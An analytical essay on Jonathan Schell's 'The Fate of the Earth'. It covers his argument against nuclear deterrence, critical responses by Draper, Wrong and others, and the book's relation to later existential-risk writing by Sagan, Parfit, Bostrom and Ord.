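Nuclear deterrence works only if each side believes that the other would retaliate. Schell thought the doctrine was right that neither superpower could win a nuclear war, but he also thought it contained "a monumental logical mistake". If deterrence failed and a Soviet attack destroyed the United States, the surviving American leaders, in bunkers or in planes with nowhere to land, would still have missiles but no country to defend. Retaliating would save nobody and might cause human extinction. Schell asked how a threat to do something so pointless could be credible.

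Strategists had seen the difficulty. Herman Kahn suggested that a government might deter an attack best by seeming irrationally committed to retaliating, and thought the commitment would have to be real. Thomas Schelling suggested leaving the outcome partly to chance, so that a confrontation could lead to war even if nobody chose it. Schell was appalled that anyone would want the people in charge of nuclear weapons to cultivate madness or loss of control. But he accepted that real leaders might retaliate for revenge, that no attacker could predict what would happen, and that leaders on both sides felt a natural horror of starting such a war.

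His political objection was that nations keep nuclear weapons to protect their interests as well as to prevent nuclear war. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter warned that the United States would repel any attempt to control the Persian Gulf "by any means necessary, including military force". Schell compared the nuclear powers to people in a room with a single bomb, each holding a switch that would kill them all. They assure one another that the bomb is there to keep everyone safe, and then threaten to set it off whenever they quarrel over their possessions.

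Schell thought nations would not give up nuclear weapons until they had another way to settle disputes. They would have to give up conventional weapons too, since a country losing a conventional war would be strongly tempted to build nuclear ones. He wrote that "we must lay down our arms, relinquish sovereignty, and found a political system" for settling disputes peacefully. He did not describe this system, and left the "awesome, urgent tasks" of designing and building it to others.

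His immediate proposals were much more modest. He wanted people to make their wish for survival known, perhaps by phoning a friend or holding a local meeting, and governments to at least freeze the deployment of nuclear weapons. Better still, the superpowers would halve their arsenals, as the former American diplomat George Kennan had suggested, and the nuclear powers would hold talks on preventing accidental war. Schell compared such measures to giving aspirin to a patient who needs surgery, which does no harm unless someone claims that aspirin is enough.

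### The book and the freeze movement

The book attracted wide attention before it was published. Two weeks before publication, Time magazine called it "powerful but flawed" and a "highbrow blockbuster". By the end of April it had reached a third printing. Kirkus Reviews found it the most passionate of the new anti-nuclear books. A newspaper column that April, *Reagan's nuclear scare backfires to own nation* (1982), joked that The New Yorker "can usually guarantee an article obscurity simply by publishing it", but people were talking about Schell's.

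Stanford University Press quotes two of the warmest early reviews on its page for *The Fate of the Earth and The Abolition* (2000), a later joint edition. The New York Times Book Review called the book "a work of enormous force", and Max Lerner guessed in The New Republic that it would become the classic statement of a new awareness of the nuclear danger. A publisher would choose favorable reviews, but even the historian Theodore Draper, one of the book's fiercest critics, complained in The New York Review of Books of its "rapturously favorable reception".

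*The Fate of the Earth* appeared as Americans were rallying behind a nuclear freeze, a proposal that both superpowers stop adding to their arsenals. The sociologist Dennis Wrong reported in Partisan Review (1983) that the book became "almost instantly a scriptural text" for the peace movement, and that some protest groups named themselves after it. When Schell died in 2014, the environmental writer Bill McKibben credited the book with an "outsized role in catalyzing the nuclear-freeze movement", a tribute quoted in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*.

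McKibben was a friend and protégé of Schell's, and he may have given the book too much credit. Schell himself mentions in the opening pages that public opinion in Europe and the United States was already stirring. In 1982 Time attributed the new interest largely to the Reagan administration, whose officials kept suggesting that the United States could fight and win a nuclear war. Their remarks drew voters to freeze resolutions and readers to books on nuclear weapons. Some 250 such books were available that year, more than ten times as many as a decade earlier. Schell probably strengthened a movement that had already begun.

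### Does deterrence need a reason to retaliate?

Brian Martin had attacked Schell's science, and the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen objected in Reason's *Irresponsible Warnings* that Schell's philosophy and remedy both stemmed from his belief that humanity was in mortal danger. Schell's argument that extinction is an infinite stake does depend on that belief, but his argument about retaliation requires only that the two countries at war would be destroyed. The political critics concentrated on the argument about retaliation.

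Draper made the fullest case against it in his article for The New York Review of Books, "How Not to Think About Nuclear War" (July 1982). He opposed the Reagan administration's plans for fighting a long nuclear war, calling them "grotesque and mindless". But he thought Schell had rejected the one thing that was keeping the peace, which was deterrence. Schell had conceded that it was "an open question" whether the leaders of a ruined country would retaliate. Draper replied that this uncertainty was enough to deter an attack, because no sane attacker would risk a whole country on the answer. And if a large attack might wreck the ozone layer, as Schell believed, the attacker would be risking suicide even if nobody fired back.

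Draper is right, because a threat can deter even if carrying it out would be pointless, as long as the other side cannot be sure that it is empty. Schell concedes most of the point when he lists reasons why leaders might retaliate.

Draper was less fair elsewhere. He objected that a surprise attack could hardly destroy every American missile, especially those on submarines, but Schell had assumed that the missiles would survive an attack that destroyed the country. Draper also accused him of "tinkering with evidence" by treating Carter's warning about the Gulf as a nuclear threat. Carter had not mentioned nuclear weapons, but Draper did not mention that Schell also cited a newspaper report of a Defense Department study, apparently leaked by the administration, which said that the United States should consider using nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded northern Iran.

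Wrong (1983) asked why either superpower would begin by destroying the other's cities. He argued that an attacker would do better to aim at missile silos and bombers, and that the victim would then still have a country to defend and a reason to fight. This is a gap in Schell's argument, though Wrong acknowledged that even such a "surgical" strike might kill ten or twenty million people. Schell expected any use of nuclear weapons to escalate, and if he was right, strikes on weapons would soon lead to strikes on cities.

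Schell spends only a few lines of his chapter on a better argument against relying on deterrence, which is that it offers at best "a slightly extended term of residence on earth" before somebody makes a fatal mistake. Fear of retaliation can prevent a deliberate attack but not a false alarm. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, and a mistake is not inevitable just because it is possible. But because the risk accumulates, Draper's defence that deterrence "may not be foolproof" is less reassuring over a century than over a single year.

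In *The Confidence Game*, Leon Wieseltier looked back after thirty years on *Nuclear War, Nuclear Peace* (1983), his short book defending deterrence. He had argued that deterrence "may be supported but not celebrated", because it manages a terrible danger without abolishing it. This is close to what Schell said about aspirin, but the two disagreed about whether anything better than deterrence was possible.

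Wrong also asked whether Schell valued survival so highly that surrender to the Soviet Union would be acceptable. He knew several people who said the book had convinced them that all nuclear powers open to persuasion should disarm at once, though he suspected they had long leaned that way. Schell denied that he wanted this. He asked all nations to disarm together, and supported strong measures against Soviet-sponsored repression in Poland. But if the stake really were infinite, and surrender made extinction less likely, it seems he could object to surrender only by appealing to the moral limits he had set on the pursuit of survival.

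### *The Abolition*

Draper also objected to Schell's remedy. If we must "reinvent the world" to control nuclear weapons, he wrote, our chances must be "somewhere near the vanishing point". He mocked the idea that phone calls to friends would lead to global disarmament, but ignored the freeze and the halving of arsenals that Schell proposed on the next page. Two academics who wrote to The New York Review of Books in Schell's defence granted that he was "often hyperbolic and vague", but agreed with his main message that no aim for which nations have gone to war could be achieved with nuclear weapons.

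Schell answered the complaint in *The Abolition* (1984), in which he looked for a way to get rid of nuclear weapons without a world government. He based his plan on a suggestion from the earlier book, that in a disarmed world "knowledge is the deterrent". Nations would agree to abolish nuclear weapons but keep their sovereignty, their conventional weapons, and existing borders and political arrangements. If one nation cheated, the others would still know how to build nuclear weapons and could do so in response.

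According to a 2020 review in The New Republic, Schell's plan called for international inspectors to look for cheating and missile defences to add protection. Schell still hoped that nations would eventually give up their sovereignty, but he thought they could abolish nuclear weapons first.

This is a large retreat from 1982, when Schell called it "thoroughly implausible" that nations could keep conventional weapons and sovereignty without returning to nuclear ones. His earlier worry still applies, because in a serious crisis each side would fear that the other was secretly rebuilding, and might race to finish first. But a false alarm would start a building programme rather than a war, and governments would have weeks or months to discover the mistake. That is a gain on his imaginary clock, and it reduces the risk of accidental war, the danger that deterrence handles worst.

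A former British chief scientific adviser on defence, reviewing *The Abolition* in The New York Review of Books, called it "a sad letdown". He wanted to know whose status quo the agreement would preserve, who would preserve it and how. As he saw it, Schell was telling governments to "agree to agree". The book explains why nations might keep such an agreement once they had made it, but a government that trusted its nuclear weapons to protect it would still need a reason to sign.

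### The 2020 edition

Library of America, a non-profit publisher of American classics, reissued both books in 2020 together with *The Unconquerable World* (2003), Schell's study of nonviolence. The reviewer for The New Republic called the nuclear books "two of the only enduring books ever written about nuclear weapons" and noted that most protest literature from the period was out of print. Draper had called Schell a utopian, but this reviewer thought his programme no less realistic than the belief that the present arrangement could last. The reviewer mainly criticised Schell for saying little about domestic politics or the economics of the arms race.

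The volume's editor, the historian Martin Sherwin, went further in his interview with Library of America. He said that Schell's thinking "underpinned" the later calls for abolition by Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, all veterans of American foreign and defence policy, and had perhaps inspired Barack Obama's 2009 speech in Prague. He offered no evidence that any of them had taken the idea from Schell. Sherwin also praised *The Fate of the Earth* for making it "crystal clear exactly how a nuclear war would eliminate the human species", although Schell himself had called such certainty a misrepresentation.

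## How much did later thinking about existential risk take from Schell?

Philosophers now discuss human extinction as one kind of existential risk, a term that covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of what they write resembles *The Fate of the Earth*, but few of the similarities can be traced to it. The astronomer Carl Sagan knew the book, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quotes it. The field's central argument is older and comes from utilitarian philosophy. Those who developed it also put numbers on the loss, which Schell refused to do.

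### Had anyone asked the question before?

Schell asked what the unborn mean to us, and wrote that "no one has ever thought to ask this question before our time", because no earlier generation could have destroyed the species. Taken literally, the claim is false. In the nineteenth century the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a case like Schell's sterilisation example, except that everyone refuses to have children instead of being sterilised by a chemical. He called this the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view.

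The idea of extinction also has a long past. The historian Thomas Moynihan found hundreds of books on the history of the apocalypse but none on the history of human extinction, and wrote one. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the idea took its present form through a long series of distinctions, disagreements and discoveries. Schell himself drew one of these distinctions, between extinction and Judgment Day. Some Christian fundamentalists identified nuclear war with Armageddon. Schell replied that on Judgment Day God raises the dead and gives them justice, whereas a nuclear war would be "utterly meaningless".

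Several writers of the nuclear age had come even closer. Schell quotes Bertrand Russell, who in November 1945 asked the House of Lords to consider the bomb "from the point of view of the future of mankind". In *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene*, Van Munster and Sylvest (2021) add Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international relations who, like Schell, drew on Hannah Arendt. In 1961 Morgenthau complained that people thought of nuclear death as "only a quantitative extension" of earlier mass destruction, when in his view it had changed the meaning of human existence.

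They also compare Schell with Günther Anders, a German philosopher of technology and Arendt's first husband. Anders wanted people to find the "courage to fear". He called for historians "turned forwards", and Schell wrote that we must become "historians of the future". When a German magazine accused Schell of plagiarism, Anders supported the charge and joked that the pearl in the shell "is not Schell, but Anders". He admitted he had not finished the book. A court cleared Schell of the charge.

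The nearest precedent for Schell's ethics is probably Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979. Jonas argued that a person may risk his own life but not the life of humanity, and that we have no right to gamble with the existence of future generations to improve our own lives. Schell made almost the same argument three years later in his reply to Karl Jaspers.

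So Schell was not the first to ask, but he added to the earlier work. In the early 1970s he asked Arendt why she had written so little about the bomb, and she answered, "You do it! You have it in your bones." He took her idea of natality, the capacity to begin something new that comes with every birth, and applied it to the whole species, writing, "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth." He also connected this idea to the atmospheric science of his day in more detail than any of these earlier writers had.

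### Sagan's 500 trillion people

Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, was the first of Schell's immediate successors to estimate how many people would never be born if humanity went extinct. He objected to the argument that a war killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than one killing several hundred million, because counting only those who die in the war "conceals its full impact". He assumed that the population would stay at about five billion, that people would live for about a hundred years, and that humanity would last ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, so 500 trillion people would be yet to come, a million times the number killed in a war with 500 million deaths.

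The result depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. If it lasted only one million years, the figure would fall to 50 trillion, which is still 100,000 times the toll of the smaller war. Sagan's point therefore holds even if his assumption is far off, but not if people who never exist lose nothing, an objection he did not discuss.

Sagan knew of Schell's book, since he names it in the same article. But he doesn't cite it for the 500 trillion, and Schell had given no such figure. Sagan also mentioned other losses, including culture, science and the significance of the ancestors who had contributed to their descendants' future. These are close to what Schell said about the common world, though Sagan could easily have thought of them himself. The clearest borrowing was by Schell from Sagan. Van Munster and Sylvest note that Schell gave several pages of *The Abolition* to nuclear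 winter.

Van Munster and Sylvest also contrast Schell with Sagan's group and its critics, all of whom, they say, saw extinction as the extreme case of mass death. This is unfair to Sagan, who cared about the unborn as much as Schell did. The two men differed over whether to count the unborn and over what to do about nuclear weapons. Schell wanted to abolish them. Sagan thought a climatic catastrophe became possible above a threshold somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, so he wanted to cut the world's arsenals by more than 90 per cent. He thought the thousand or so warheads that remained could still deter an attack.

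Sagan also took probability into account. He thought it wise to prepare for the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small", whereas Schell held that a possible extinction and a certain one are morally the same. The political scientist Joseph Nye attacked Schell on this point in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), calling his reasoning "a verbal sleight-of-hand". Later writers on existential risk have mostly reasoned as Sagan did.

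### Parfit's two wars

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

The world had about 4.8 billion people in 1984, so Parfit's first war would kill more than 4.7 billion and the second about 48 million more. He was therefore claiming that the loss of humanity's future outweighs the deaths of nearly everyone alive. Schell had said much the same, though he hedged it with "in a sense". Parfit's comparison is neater in one respect, because both outcomes are wars and differ mainly in whether anyone survives. But his worse war also kills more people, whereas Schell's sterilising substance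 kills nobody.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books presents Schell, Sagan and Parfit as a sequence and remarks that professional philosophers "soon" took up the idea. The dates fit, and some philosophers knew both Schell's book and Parfit's. Jefferson McMahan, for example, reviewed Schell in 1982 and was using Parfit's examples by 1986. But this doesn't show that Parfit learned the argument from Schell. Parfit credited the utilitarian version to Sidgwick, and could have arrived at it from reading Sidgwick alone.

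### Leslie, Bostrom and Ord

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie widened the subject in *The End of the World* (1996), which the same reviewer calls the first analytical survey of all the ways humanity might end. Schell had written at length only about nuclear war. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, then gave the field its name. He defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

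In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom explicitly followed Parfit in supposing that the earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people can live on it at a time, for a hundred years each, that allows 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. This is Sagan's method with a hundred times as many years and a fifth as many people alive at a time.

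Ord is the later author who demonstrably took something from Schell. Schell wrote that if humanity destroys itself, "it will be a death in the cradle—a case of infant mortality". Wink's (2023) reading notes on Ord's *The Precipice* record the phrase "infant mortality" under Schell's name. Ord (2020) also begins the book with the same picture, placing humanity "in its earliest infancy" with "a vast and extraordinary adulthood" ahead. He dedicates it to the hundred billion people who came before us, the seven billion now alive and the trillions to come, the three groups Burke described as partners in society.

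Whether the image of the cradle fits depends on how long we think humanity could live. Schell saw "more billions of years of life on earth" ahead. Ord is more cautious and expects the planet to remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If humanity, now about 200,000 years old, lasted another 200 million years, it would now be about a month old on the scale of an eighty-year life. If it lasted only another million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species, it would now be thirteen. Its extinction now would still be premature, but it would not be a death in infancy.

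Ord shares few of Schell's scientific views. He estimates that nuclear war has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Schell feared that blinded insects would leave plants unpollinated, but Ord reports that losing every pollinator would cut world crop production by only 3 to 8 per cent. The New York Review's critic writes that Schell's theory of ozone loss "has not held up". That criticism is fair for the mechanism Schell described, but soot from burning cities could destroy ozone in a different way.

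Ord thinks engineered pandemics (one in thirty) and artificial intelligence (one in ten) are much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. AI resembles nuclear weapons in that human beings create both dangers and could choose not to, but the danger from AI need not come from a wish to harm anyone. Schell thought that nuclear energy would have threatened nobody "if we had never sought to harm one another". Ord fears that people will build powerful machines to serve them and fail to give those machines the right goals, which could happen even in a world that had abolished war.

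Schell also complained that there were organisations to preserve almost everything people want "but no organization for the preservation of mankind". Research institutes like Bostrom's have since made the complaint less true, but Schell was thinking of governments, and he saw nobody in their councils who spoke for the species. Ord makes a similar complaint about money. He estimates that humanity spends less than a thousandth of one per cent of world output on preventing its own technological destruction, less than a hundredth of what it spends on ice cream.

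### Counting people and using people

Bostrom's calculation conflicts with an idea Schell thought essential, that the worth of mankind cannot be measured. Because he believed all worth comes from human beings, Schell called mankind the measurer who "is himself measureless". He feared that anyone who summed up the worth of the species by some standard would prepare the way for its extinction, since they might then find something that seemed worth more. Van Munster and Sylvest report that he refused to play a "statistical numbers game", and that the exact likelihood of extinction mattered less to him than its possibility.

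Because of this refusal, Schell could not compare policies by how much they reduce the risk, as Bostrom can. But another of his worries applies more directly to Bostrom's successors. He accused political visionaries of treating living people as "expendable bricks and mortar" for a "glorious palace" for future generations to live in, and recalled how many people had died for such projects.

Critics now say something similar about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, warned in a 2021 essay for Aeon that people who believe the stakes are so enormous could use that belief to justify terrible harm to those alive now. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books fears that Ord's reasoning would make us "moral slaves" to the future, and uses arithmetic to support the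 charge.

Suppose that every century of civilisation has the same value, V, and that humanity has a one-in-six chance of ending in each. It can expect to last six centuries, so its future is worth 6V. If we permanently halve the risk, its future is worth 12V. If we remove every man-made risk and leave only the natural ones, at about one in 10,000 per century, its future is worth 10,000V. Each gain in safety makes the next one more valuable, so on this calculation the living never reach a point where they have given up enough.

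These gains are so large because the reviewer assumes that the reductions are permanent. If we instead halved the risk for this century only, and it then returned to one in six, our chance of surviving the century would rise from ten in twelve to eleven in twelve, and survivors could expect six more centuries. The gain would be a twelfth of 6V, or half the value of one century, compared with six centuries' value from the permanent reduction. A generation that cannot make its successors keep the risk low therefore has much less reason to ruin itself for them. The reviewer also admits that Ord's actual proposals, such as more research and stronger international institutions, would not be very expensive.

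The reviewer draws on Samuel Scheffler to limit the sacrifice, arguing that we should care about humanity's future only as far as our own lives need it to have a purpose, and leave the rest to later generations. This would protect the living, but it values the unborn only for what they do for us, which Schell rejected as firmly as he rejected the palace.

Schell protects the living through his rule that nobody may use people as building material or commit crimes to prevent extinction. His refusal to count future lives does not protect them, because an infinite stake could justify demanding even more of them than 10¹⁶ lives could. Someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic can also accept Schell's rule, and so answer the critics without giving up the numbers.

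### Catastrophes with survivors

Existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive. Ord includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which it continues in a terrible form "with little or no value". Like extinction, these outcomes permanently close off better futures. Schell had the beginnings of this idea when he wrote that extinction would end the "open-ended possibilities for human development", but he did not apply it to anything short of extinction.

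Schell quoted Hannah Arendt, who wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that a victory of the concentration-camp system would mean "the same inexorable doom" for human beings as the hydrogen bomb would for the human race. Schell answered that extinction would be "the more profound oblivion". Witnesses had survived the camps, and a free world outside had listened to them, but after extinction nobody could remember or begin again.

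That answer works well for any tyranny that might one day fall, less well for Arendt's example, in which the camps have won and no free world is left, and not at all for Ord's, in which recovery is impossible by definition. Schell's theory even makes the dystopia easier to condemn than extinction. People would still be alive in it, so standards of justice and freedom would still apply, whereas he held that no standard applies to the disappearance of everyone. But his theory gives no way to compare the two, which Ord's category requires.

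### Schell and the environment

Schell's later work moved away from the subjects that Ord and Bostrom study. In 1982 he had already described the nuclear danger as the Everest of the ecological crisis, with the more visible kinds of damage as its foothills. In 2007 he wrote of an extremism of the centre, meaning that people can ruin the planet simply by carrying on with ordinary life. Van Munster and Sylvest found that when he died he was working on a book about climate change, which he had described to his German publisher as a second *Fate of the Earth*.

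Van Munster and Sylvest think scholars of international relations have wrongly neglected Schell. They credit him with an early account of extinction as different in kind from mass death, and with seeing how closely nuclear weapons and environmental damage are connected. They admit that he was inconsistent about whether only human beings matter, which a philosopher had already found "utterly puzzling". Their evidence that other fields have come to appreciate him includes a 2020 collection, *Nature and Value*, which opens with two of his essays, and a series of memorial lectures. This evidence shows that people respect his work, but it doesn't establish that later theories depend on it.

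Ord gives climate change about the same one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century as nuclear war, and ranks both well below AI. In his last essays, by contrast, Schell wanted a way of valuing other species that did not depend on their usefulness to us, though he still called human beings "the Earth's chief valuer". By that standard, the destruction of other species could be a catastrophe even if humanity survived.
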